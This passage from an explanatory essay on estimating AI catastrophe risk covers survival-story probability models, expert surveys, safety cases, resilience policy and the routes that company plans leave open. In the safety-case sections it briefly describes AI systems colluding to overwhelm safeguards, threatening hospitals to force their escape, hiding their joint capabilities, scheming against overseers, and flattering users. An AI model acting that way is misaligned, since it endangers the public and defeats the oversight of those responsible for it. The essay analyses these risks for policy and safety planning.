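| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of the chance that each of the four stories fails differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless think the model supports a risk of at least 5%, because a lower figure requires great confidence. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity would need a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if both plateaus fail, just to bring the risk down to 5%.

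### Is the estimate too low or too high?

The journal published the paper with several commentaries, which disagree about the direction of the error.

Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that a P(doom) of 6.25% is too low for someone who has no idea whether each story will come true. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of all oversight methods depend on alignment, that half will fail when alignment fails, which is when oversight is needed. Oversight's chance of success then falls from 50% to 25%, and P(doom) rises to 9.4%. If some methods also depend on a successful ban, P(doom) rises to 10.4%.

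Grossi accepts the formula, so this is more a warning about choosing its inputs than an objection. Cappelen and colleagues had already defined oversight's 50% as its chance of working once alignment has failed. But it is easy to choose 50% while imagining a world full of helpful AI, which makes the risk estimate too low.

Dung thinks the method is more likely to exaggerate the risk, because it may leave out ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and beyond human control, might keep one another in check. Each overlooked survival story makes the estimate of P(doom) too high, so the method gives an upper bound. The traditional method adds up the probabilities of the ways AI could destroy humanity, without counting any future twice. It gives a lower bound, since people may overlook some of the ways AI could do so.

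Dung recommends using both. If the survival stories gave a risk of at most 6% and the destruction stories gave at least 3%, the risk would lie between 3% and 6%. If the destruction stories instead gave at least 10%, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong. The bounds hold even if some stories have been left out, but only if the probabilities assigned to the listed stories are correct.

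In their reply to the critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend missed the party for a reason not on it. However, people can list the likely reasons because they have a lot of experience with parties, and they have no experience with superhuman AI.

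They are willing to count the existence of many competing AI systems as a fifth survival story, and argue that it might be safer than having just one system. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence has a 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 30% of them will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, humanity survives with about 30% of the resources. If they fight, or if the misaligned ones are stronger, this advantage may disappear.

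Adding a category for unknown survival stories does not solve the problem. Grossi shows that giving it a 50% chance halves P(doom) from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If the category then turned out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, P(doom) would fall to 0.4%, even though nobody had learned anything about what the stories were.

People who argue that the risk is high can exploit the same freedom. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala argued that AI could become catastrophic in several ways, so ruling out one scenario does not rule out catastrophe. Nate Soares similarly argued in 2022 that many things have to go right for humanity to survive and that any of several failures would be fatal. Both are right that a single route can be enough, but a long list of routes does not guarantee a large total risk. Ten independent routes with a 0.1% chance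 each add up to only about 1%.

#### When the probabilities are uncertain

Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that average estimates are misleading when the probabilities in a chain are themselves very uncertain. For example, someone might give each of the four survival stories 50% because it could be either very reliable, with a 90% chance of success, or nearly useless, with a 10% chance. If the stories' reliabilities are independent, there are sixteen equally likely combinations. P(doom) still averages 6.25% across them, but it is below 1% in eleven and 65.6% in one.

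If one unknown fact makes all four stories reliable or all four useless, the average rises to 32.8%. Whether companies and governments can cooperate might be such a fact, since a ban, careful alignment work and oversight all partly depend on it. The person's estimate for each story is still 50%, and only the connection between the stories has changed.

### Routes that bypass the layers

A layer that protects against one route may do nothing against another. Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction between abrupt and accumulating catastrophes to argue that a technical plateau would not prevent accumulating ones. Fairly weak AI systems could still spread through banks, governments and armies, and leave them so fragile that an ordinary shock causes a collapse.

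Cappelen and colleagues reply that this would not count as a technical plateau, because AI that can destroy humanity over several centuries is powerful enough to be dangerous. This reply keeps their categories consistent, but it makes a technical plateau harder to achieve. They also grant that the United States and China could fight a nuclear war over the AI race before either had built powerful AI. None of the four stories would prevent such a war.

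Vredenburgh also explains why accumulating risk is hard to regulate. If a company releases a thousand products and each adds an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is 9.5%. A regulator who considers one product at a time will always see large benefits and a negligible risk. The precautionary principle, that people should avoid a serious enough chance of grave harm, gives the regulator a reason to stop the releases only if they consider all thousand products together.

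The formulas for routes and layers can also show how a tradeoff affects the total. The moderate optimist gives all four stories 50%, so there is a 25% chance that both plateaus fail and extremely powerful AI exists. The total probability that misaligned AI destroys humanity is 6.25%, as before. If a permanent dictatorship also counts as doom, and there is a 20% chance that somebody uses an aligned AI to become a permanent dictator, that adds 2.5 percentage points, for a total of 8.75%.

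If researchers raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%, the risk of destruction by misaligned AI would fall to 1.25% and the risk of dictatorship would rise to 4.5%, for a total of 5.75%. Alignment still helps, but it lowers the total risk by three percentage points, rather than the five we would expect if we ignored dictatorship. Raising the chance of alignment would increase the total risk only if the chance of a dictatorship with aligned AI were higher than the chance that oversight fails to stop misaligned AI, which is 50% here.

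### Safeguards that interfere with each other

Sometimes the success of one safeguard makes another less likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with their Crucial Scenario. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI from becoming more powerful. By 2040 a system can get around the technology, and it destroys humanity. If the earlier system had destroyed the city, people might have banned further development in time.

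Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the city would raise the chance of a ban from 10% to 40%, and that the chance of doom is 20% without a ban and zero with one. The safety technology would then raise P(doom) from 12% to 18% by saving the city. This assumes the technology is useless against later systems. If it also lowered the risk without a ban from 20% to below 13.3%, it would save the city and make humanity safer.

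The scenario also assumes that only a real disaster can bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues mention that a narrow escape might be enough, and the swarm of agents that alarmed Amodei in 2026 did minimal damage. But eleven weeks after his essay, that incident had led to no new laws, and a large disaster may not lead to a ban either. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, yet governments have not banned cars or most sources of air pollution.

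Cappelen and colleagues propose "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn any accident that does happen into support for a ban. They do not recommend letting disasters happen, but they add that people who take accident leveraging seriously may prefer holding companies liable after an accident to licensing products beforehand, partly because liability prevents fewer accidents. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept the rules loose in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a mere means. The reply is that accident leveraging does not support causing or allowing accidents, but this is hard to reconcile with preferring liability partly because it prevents fewer of them.

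Two other critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggest that unrest over rapid automation could serve as the warning instead. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it. Workers' protests have usually delayed machines without stopping them, although an old law inspired by such worries still forbids drivers in New Jersey to pump their own petrol. Unrest in one country also puts little pressure on another. And the faster AI spreads through the economy, the harder it becomes to give up, so relying on unrest to bring about a ban could also make gradual disempowerment more likely.

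#### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take the idea further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They describe a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher but cannot prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her makes the fall likely to kill her rather than break a few bones.

The paper argues that AI safety may work like the chalk. If a serious failure is certain, if failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and if safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful, then those measures make that failure worse. The argument does not apply to every precaution, since locking a front door, for example, does not make burglars more dangerous.

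Whether a safeguard is worth having depends on how likely failure remains with it in place. Suppose that without a safeguard AI would cause a failure that killed 10,000 people, while with the safeguard any failure would come later and kill a million. The safeguard is worth having only if it has more than a 99% chance of preventing the later failure. The paper gives reasons to doubt that AI safety can meet this standard. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and preventing all harm takes far more precision than causing some. Even if safety and danger grew at the same pace, danger would occasionally get ahead.

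But later failures matter too. In another of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. If we do, the first successful attack will be the much bigger one on the town. Saving the village is still obviously right, because the town and the city were going to be attacked anyway. The paper accepts this but questions whether later AI disasters are equally certain, since an early accident might help prevent them.

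The argument is most convincing for measures whose main effect is to let companies release stronger systems sooner. It is weaker for measures that limit the damage no matter how powerful AI becomes. The paper's example is handles fixed to the cliff, which help the climber go higher but also give her something to grab when she falls.

A ban can interfere with other layers too. Grossi imagines a frightening incident that leads governments to cut off funding for AI research. If somebody built a powerful system anyway, researchers would have to oversee it with outdated methods. Grossi thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged work on safer reactors and left the world relying on old ones.

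### Plans that need everything to go right

A plan can also fail because it depends on too many assumptions. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, identifies eight conditions behind Google DeepMind's technical safety plan, the one by Shah and colleagues:

1. AI capabilities improve fairly predictably, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. When stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
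3. Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it does not need to be aligned.
6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable.
7. AI that is capable enough to solve alignment is not already an existential threat.
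8. AI that falls short of superintelligence can solve alignment in principle.

Dickens thinks the whole plan fails if any of these eight conditions is false. He gives no probabilities, but if each had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight were true. For the plan to have a 90% chance of success, each condition would need to be 98.7% likely.

The true figure could well be higher than 43%, because the conditions are related. If capabilities improve predictably, there is more likely to be time to respond, and the dangerous level is easier to identify. The plan also partly protects against its own failures by including safeguards for a model that turns out to be misaligned. Dickens acknowledges this protection but wants much more of it.

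People can disagree even about what a condition means. In a discussion of *On Google's Safety Plan*, someone writing on behalf of the plan said it is meant to handle jumps larger than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That makes the assumption of predictable progress easier to satisfy, but the same person admitted that the assumption could be wrong and that progress could be very fast even without jumps.

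Dickens calls a plan that relies on a single chain of steps "depth-first" and a plan that includes several actions that work under different conditions "breadth-first". If three actions each need a different condition with a 50% chance of holding, a plan that needs only one of them to work has an 87.5% chance of success, while a plan that needs all three has a 12.5% chance. Condition 5 is already breadth-first because it offers three alternatives. Dickens wants companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed. He considers Barnett and Scher's comparison of four scenarios the broadest plan so far.

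Breadth in this sense is different from covering many routes. A company could have five independent ways to prevent loss of control and nothing that would stop its chief executive from staging a coup. Its total risk would still be at least as high as the risk of the coup.

### Where would real probabilities come from?

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill everyone. Estimates of P(doom) range from almost zero to Yampolskiy's 99% or more, and they are hard to compare because some people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

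We have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so we can either break the question into parts, as Cappelen and colleagues do, or ask people who have thought about it. Breaking it into parts does not remove the disagreement. Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that AI systems could have goals that conflict with ours and still not destroy us, just as states with conflicting interests usually do not destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that rivals of similar strength deter states, whereas humans may be too weak to deter superintelligent AI. Which argument one accepts changes the probability one assigns to alignment, and therefore P(doom).

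Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) made an early attempt to divide the risk by route in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They sent the survey to 135 researchers, and 75 responded. Respondents had to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how it had probably happened. The options were a takeover by a single superintelligence, two slower ways of losing control, war, misuse, and "other scenarios".

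The median answers for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" got 20%. Individual researchers disagreed strongly, and 96% of them gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The similar medians for the named scenarios do not mean that researchers agreed those routes were equally likely.

These percentages are shares of the risk, not the probabilities of each catastrophe. For a researcher who thought the total risk was 20%, a share of 12.5% would mean a probability of 2.5%. If the shares were accurate, closing any one named route would leave most of the risk in place. But the survey is five years old, so its respondents had not seen today's AI systems.

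More recent surveys divide the risk differently. In the 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave each risk its own probability, but the risks overlap. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance. The chance that at least one of them does so is between 21.5% and 38.1%, depending on how often both would cause the same catastrophe.

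The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled participants at a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. They did not give separate probabilities for each route. But 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI. On average, the respondents slightly favoured putting fewer resources into preventing takeovers by misaligned AI.

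That preference does not show that they consider a human takeover more likely. One respondent had focused on whatever seemed most neglected, and another thought that national security agencies would probably deal with bioterrorism anyway. The sample is also unrepresentative, since people who doubt that AI is dangerous rarely attend such meetings. One commenter complained that the invitations favoured a particular circle and that widely read memos had promoted human takeover as a risk to prioritise. An organiser replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the memos.

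Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* shows how much survey results depend on who is asked. Only 3% of the AI researchers it surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use and 7% for jobs. These figures are not probabilities either, because a person's greatest worry may be something likely and moderately bad.

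The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts between May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe of that size a 2% chance by 2100. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives it a 10% chance, and gives a catastrophe of that size from any cause a 15% chance. The pace of progress therefore acts much like the race in the earlier example. This measure excludes any disempowerment in which few people die.

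The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected this to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. The order could be quite different for catastrophes that threaten civilisation, because a faulty power grid can easily kill 50 people but is much less likely to kill a billion.

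Some of the forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the dangers that do not involve AI were also substantial. If the first group is right, the probability of each route will become harder to estimate, because a future pandemic or war might involve several routes at once.

These disagreements can change which plan is best. In the example with four routes, halving the probability of every route is better than closing loss of control if loss of control has a probability below about 15%, and worse if it is above that. Expert estimates differ by much more than the gap between 10% and 15%, so a planner who cannot settle the question has reason to prefer measures that do reasonably well in either case, such as slowing a race that makes every route more likely.

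## Must a single plan cover every route?

Some people think that a safety plan fails if it leaves any major route open. The argument is short:

1. One open route is enough for a catastrophe.
2. A credible plan makes catastrophe unlikely overall.
3. Therefore, a credible plan covers every major route.

One open route is enough for a catastrophe, but an open route may be very unlikely to lead to one. The word "major" in the conclusion allows for this. On a sensible reading, a route is major if leaving it unaddressed would push the total risk above the level people accept. Whether a route is major depends partly on what others are doing. For example, a terrorist with a chatbot is a major danger if laboratories sell DNA to anyone who orders it, but perhaps not if they all screen their orders.

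We can expect a credible plan for the whole world to make catastrophe unlikely overall, but not every plan has to. A hospital's infection-control plan can be excellent without mentioning fire, as long as the hospital also has a fire plan. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that all the plans together must cover every major route. One plan can leave a route to others if they actually deal with it.

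A safety plan has to meet a higher standard if a developer uses it to justify building a dangerous system. The developer then has to consider every major route to catastrophe that the system would open, including those it cannot close itself. A partial plan may be well worth carrying out and still not justify building the system.

### The case for dividing the work

Few alignment researchers believe that solving alignment would be enough to make the world safe, and many also support regulation or international agreements. They specialise for the same reason people in biosafety do. Engineers design secure laboratories, while others persuade institutes to use them, argue against the riskiest experiments or try to catch bioterrorists. A secure design is useless if nobody adopts it, but engineers can keep designing while someone else works on adoption.

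In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the limits of such work at the start of his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely get the main benefits from them, and have so far avoided losing control. They need not be able to build still more powerful systems safely, keep up with reckless competitors, or prevent a loss of control in the next few decades. One developer could therefore solve the problem while another developer's rogue system was loose. The benefits only have to be available, so a totalitarian regime that used its obedient system for oppression could also have solved it.

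Carlsmith says that a solution in this sense is not "enough on its own". Carlsmith defines it narrowly partly to keep the series about technical questions, and partly because some ways of making the world secure would require frightening amounts of central control. Carlsmith writes that "it is not for us to solve the whole future", and hopes that safe superintelligent systems would help with what remains, for example by designing their successors or helping governments to cooperate.

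This is a reasonable way to limit a research programme, but the system would help whoever controlled it. A president who wanted to abolish elections would get superintelligent advice on how to do it. Leaving that problem for later is safe only if other people are already working on who will control such systems.

Reducing one risk can be worthwhile even if the others stay as they are. In the earlier example with four invented probabilities, closing the most likely route removed more than a third of the total risk. The main reasons not to do this work would be that it made another route more dangerous, or that the same people could achieve more elsewhere.

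### When everyone leaves a route to someone else

Dividing the work among organisations succeeds only if somebody checks that their projects would together make AI safe. One test is to imagine that a project succeeds completely and ask whether AI would then be safe. If researchers found a way to control even a misaligned superintelligence, somebody would still have to make every developer use it. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, somebody would still have to verify the agreement and deal with countries that had not signed it. Technical researchers may expect policy specialists to take care of adoption while those specialists are busy with chip exports or bioterrorism. Enforcement will likewise be neglected if every organisation assumes that another is working on it.

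A company's plan and a government's law can also both miss the same route. Google DeepMind's technical plan leaves out structural risks, and California's law covers only harm from a single incident, so neither covers gradual disempowerment.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of gaps. Companies adapt and combine one another's models, which blurs the line between developer and user. They also have no standard way to record who is responsible where one company's product connects to another's.

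A shared plan for the whole field would make such gaps easier to see. Funders could move money to routes nobody was working on, and even a poor plan might help by giving people something definite to criticise and improve. But if the plan rested on a false assumption, it could mislead everyone at once. Researchers are also unlikely to agree on one strategy when they disagree about whether structural risk is a category.

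A more modest option is a shared list of problems, each assigned to somebody, which would leave people free to disagree about methods. For each unsolved problem in risk management, Ziosi and colleagues similarly name the kinds of organisation best placed to work on it, such as developers, standards bodies or outside evaluators. However, those organisations have no obligation to accept the assignment.

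### How a safety case works

Safety engineers have a well-developed method, called a safety case, for showing that the parts of an argument together support its conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since adopted it.

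In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the method to advanced AI. A developer would argue that the chance of its systems causing a catastrophe during a set period is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. The right-hand column of this table applies their six steps to the earlier example of an AI agent that runs electricity grids.

| Step | What the developer does | The grid agent |
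|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the whole system | Lists the AI models, other software and people involved, and where they will work | Copies of the agent at forty utilities, the programs that monitor them, and the engineers on duty |
| 2. Name the unacceptable outcomes | Turns "no catastrophe" into specific claims | No blackout across a whole region; no hacker gains control |
| 3. Justify assumptions about the setting | Shows that users and security will be as expected | Utilities protect their passwords and follow the terms of use |
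| 4. Divide the system | Finds parts small enough to analyse | One copy of the agent with its monitor |
| 5. Assess each part alone | Argues that no part is likely to cause a named outcome by itself | One copy can disconnect only one district |
| 6. Assess the parts together | Looks for outcomes that several parts could cause jointly | Many copies disconnect their districts at the same moment |

In the fifth step, the developer can argue that a part cannot cause the outcome, that controls would prevent the outcome, or that the part reliably behaves well. If a system is too complex for people to judge, the developer might rely on AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.

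The last step matters because systems that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. Clymer and colleagues imagine AI systems that attack at once and overwhelm the safeguards, or threaten to shut down hospitals and power grids unless people help them escape. Systems could also pool their knowledge to design a weapon that none could design alone. To test for this, a developer could measure how the quality of weapons research changes as the number of cooperating systems rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, but the systems might hide how much better they work together.

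#### An outcome that nobody names

After the second step, the argument covers only the outcomes on the list. Suppose the list omits a government using the grid agent to cut power to cities where people are protesting. The developer shows that the utilities are legitimate customers, that hackers cannot get in, and that the agent reliably follows instructions. All of this may be true, and the safety case may be sound for the outcomes it covers. But the agent's obedience, which the developer cites as evidence of safety, would let the government black out the cities.

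Definitions can exclude routes too. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so a bloodless coup might not qualify. They also say a developer's systems cause a catastrophe only if it would have been unlikely without the systems' direct involvement, so a war that broke out because one state feared another's AI might not count. The developer also argues for safety one period at a time, which makes gradual disempowerment hard to catch because the loss of influence in each period may be small.

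A developer may name the right outcome but overlook some of the routes to it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case for a company called RobotCorp. Part of the case was an argument that the AI could not cause harm by scheming (secretly working against its overseers) because it lacked stealth and an awareness of its own situation. But nobody had proved that every route to the harm required these abilities. The complete safety case fixed this gap by examining the routes separately and adding safeguards.

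#### Who looks for what is missing?

Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice. As a remedy, they propose that independent experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. A regulator would then hear both sides, as a court does.

Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases have a poor record. An official review proposed them after a British military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, but as a replacement for safety cases. Britain's defence ministry rejected the proposal. This doesn't show that outside critics would be useless for AI, where there are far fewer past accidents to learn from. But a regulator would need to give the critics enough money, time and access to find what the developer had missed.

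Their larger complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. Aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout the design process, not merely because test flights don't crash. A safety case focused on release can also miss routes to catastrophe that open earlier. A spy can steal a model during training, and a chief executive can misuse one that the company never releases.

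### Routes that nobody has listed

Developers could miss fewer outcomes if they searched more methodically. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that leading companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. Older industries have several such methods. In one, the hazard and operability study, engineers take each feature of a process and apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". Engineers who applied "more" to the grid agent's instructions would have to ask what it does when it receives two at once, which could have exposed the flaw behind the blackout.

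Such methods suit machines with clear boundaries and predictable parts. Ziosi and colleagues list several reasons why frontier AI is harder:

- Some dangers have no precedent, and databases of past incidents mostly contain those that people chose to report.
- Many harms appear only after other companies have built a model into their products.
- Competition and other feedback between organisations do not fit methods that trace a simple chain of causes.
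- Many safeguards are too new for anyone to know how well they work in practice.

They also repeat a warning that lists of AI risks can give a false sense of completeness. Guide words are unlikely to prompt an engineer assessing a grid agent to consider whether citizens could lose their political influence.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer made the strongest demand for coverage in 2025, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which MIRI published as the authors' own view. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and argued that addressing every pathway a company knows about is very different from addressing every important one. They compared AI development to crossing a minefield, where a company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones it still can't detect. They found that most frameworks attempt the first task, some make progress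 on the second, and the third is largely absent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise found that most of the twelve companies it assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

Collman and colleagues argue that addressing "almost all" catastrophic threats from superintelligence would still mean losing, because against something strongly optimised to exploit weaknesses, covering 99% of the possible attacks may mean stopping only 1% of attacks. This is convincing for a hacker or a misaligned superintelligence, which would look for whatever the defenders had missed. It is less convincing for accidents, which aren't aimed at gaps in the defences. Covering 99% of the likely faults in a power grid, for example, should prevent most blackouts.

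#### Putting a number on the unknown

A plan cannot reasonably be required to list every unknown route, because nobody can. Collman and colleagues ask instead for an estimate of the total risk that includes a figure for unidentified dangers. They also want companies to say how reliable their safeguards are, how often their tests miss a dangerous ability, and how much remaining risk they will accept, and to stop if the total is too high. A company could then no longer leave out a danger because it doesn't understand it yet, but it might be justified in doing so if it estimated the probability at below 0.1% and gave its reasons.

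Aviation has such standards. Under American rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. But aviation engineers have decades of flights and tests to learn from. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no comparable basis, because forecasters can't count past AI catastrophes, as insurers count car accidents, or calculate the odds, as poker players do.

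Collman and colleagues accept that the number may be a guess, but think that publishing it would still let others challenge it. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the guess as a measurement. A company that puts the risk from unknown routes at 0.01% reveals how much it thinks it knows, but its guess doesn't protect anyone from those routes.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should prepare for unpredictable harm by building resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. A hospital with its own generator can keep operating whether the grid fails because of a faulty AI agent, a hacker or a storm. Stricter controls on dangerous biological materials hinder a terrorist whether or not AI helped design the pathogen.

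They divide the possible measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the ability to respond, through research, technical expertise in government and international cooperation;
- measures that are useful however AI develops, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading power and capability more widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

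Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. The last group would reduce the concentration of power but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still pursue it cautiously, with governments ready to change course. But they consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, and someone who thinks it likely would have good reason to leave the last group out.

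Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), contrasts resilience with restrictions on who can have powerful AI. Restrictions depend on a single chokepoint, so one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat them, while resilience spreads defences across society. When worms began to spread across the early internet, people improved their software, repaired flaws faster and paid researchers to report them, rather than restricting access to computers. The essay acknowledges that this transition was painful and that for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites.

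Governments have nevertheless invested little in resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect this is because resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and many others to work together, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with little help. Resilience also depends on people using the resources they have, but software maintainers, for example, have repaired few of the flaws listed in Anthropic's public ledger.

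Resilience helps least with the routes that people fear most. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, it raises Q, the chance of avoiding every endpoint after a catastrophe has happened. But nobody can recover from a disaster that kills everyone, a hostile superintelligence could dismantle the defences before anyone used them, and gradual disempowerment could weaken the institutions that are supposed to respond. Resilience is therefore a good answer to unknown routes that leave people alive and able to act. People need to prevent the other catastrophes, which may require being able to stop a project before they know exactly what is wrong with it.

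### Conditions on a partial plan

A partial plan can be credible if its authors state which routes they have left out, make sure that somebody is responsible for those routes, and show that the plan does not make them more dangerous.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* already expects companies to justify and document the risks they exclude. A good justification might be that another organisation is better placed to deal with the risk, or that there is evidence that the risk is very small. Anyone who excludes a risk should also limit their claims accordingly. Carlsmith does this by listing what a solution to alignment would not achieve. A company that leaves out coups can say that its model is unlikely to escape, but not that it is safe.

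For responsibility, Feakins and colleagues describe two tools that safety engineers use. A hazard log records each danger and the action that somebody has to take. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept the danger that remains or spend more on reducing it. In Britain, the owner generally has to keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. An entry for a route that an AI company had left out might look like this:

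| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does the plan leave out? | Use of the model by a head of state to seize power |
| Why? | The company cannot decide how the armed forces command their systems |
| Who is responsible? | The legislature's defence committee |
| Have they agreed? | Not yet |
| When will the company reconsider? | Before it sells the model to the armed forces |

The fourth row is the most important. If the company names a committee that has not accepted the task, the route remains as open as before. Some routes may have no possible owner. For example, no institution has authority over every state that might start a war over AI. In such cases, the company should record that nobody is responsible, so that readers at least don't assume somebody is. It should also be cautious about accepting the remaining risk itself, because most of the people who would suffer have no say in its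 decisions. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators and users, as well as developers, need to decide how much risk to tolerate.

To show that a plan does not worsen the routes it leaves out, planners have to check each safeguard against those routes. They can ask who gains power from the safeguard, who could remove it, and how a rival would react. Feakins and colleagues give a small example of a tradeoff between risks. Training a model on human feedback makes harmful answers less likely but may make the model more inclined to flatter its users, and the risk owner can knowingly accept that tradeoff. Planners could likewise record that closing a model to the public hinders terrorists but gives a few executives exclusive access.

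The comparison also needs a fixed baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers often measure the risk a model adds against a baseline that changes, such as a competitor's latest model. If companies accept any model that is at most 5% riskier than the one before, the risk per model can more than double after fifteen releases.

How much evidence a plan needs depends on what the planner is about to do. A researcher publishing an alignment method may need only a paragraph on how a dictator might use it. A company that trains a model to obey its chief executive without exception needs much stronger evidence, and it cannot leave coups out of its plan on the grounds that preventing them is the government's job.

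## Which routes do existing plans cover?

Leading AI companies have published plans for preventing catastrophe, and California and the European Union have written rules for such plans. Almost all of these documents deal with terrorists who use AI and with AI that escapes human control. They offer much less protection against war, gradual disempowerment, or a seizure of power by an AI company's leaders.

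### Google DeepMind's technical plan

Of the four areas of risk that Shah and colleagues distinguish, their plan addresses misuse and misalignment and leaves out mistakes and structural risks.

To prevent misuse, the company tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. If it could, the company trains the model to refuse, restricts who can use it, monitors users' requests and protects the weights from theft. A separate team then tries to defeat these safeguards. The team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because real attackers may try much harder. To deal with misalignment, developers try to train an aligned model by improving their oversight of it, partly with help from other AI systems. In case that fails, they also limit what the model can access and monitor what it does.

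In this scheme, a mistake is harm that the AI didn't know it would cause. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most such harm, because there is no adversary trying to get around it. They point out that safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. But the comparison with people is imperfect, because many copies of one agent could easily make the same mistake at the same time, which human operators rarely do.

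The plan also excludes structural risks, but Shah and colleagues expect some of their technical work to help with them. If developers can train a model towards any target, regulators can hold models to standards that are too vague to write as exact rules. Shah and colleagues call technical work "only half of the picture" and want governance to supply the rest.

Shah and colleagues' four areas leave out harm that the developer itself intends. They define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as an AI knowingly doing so. If the chief executive of an AI company orders its model to help overthrow the government, the model is doing what its developer intends, so this is neither misuse nor misalignment. It is not a mistake, because the model knows what it is doing, and it is not structural, because a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented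 it. Shah and colleagues do propose limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own, which would hinder a lone insider, but the purpose of that measure is to prevent theft.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the capability thresholds at which AI needs stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. For each threshold, the company separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

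| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
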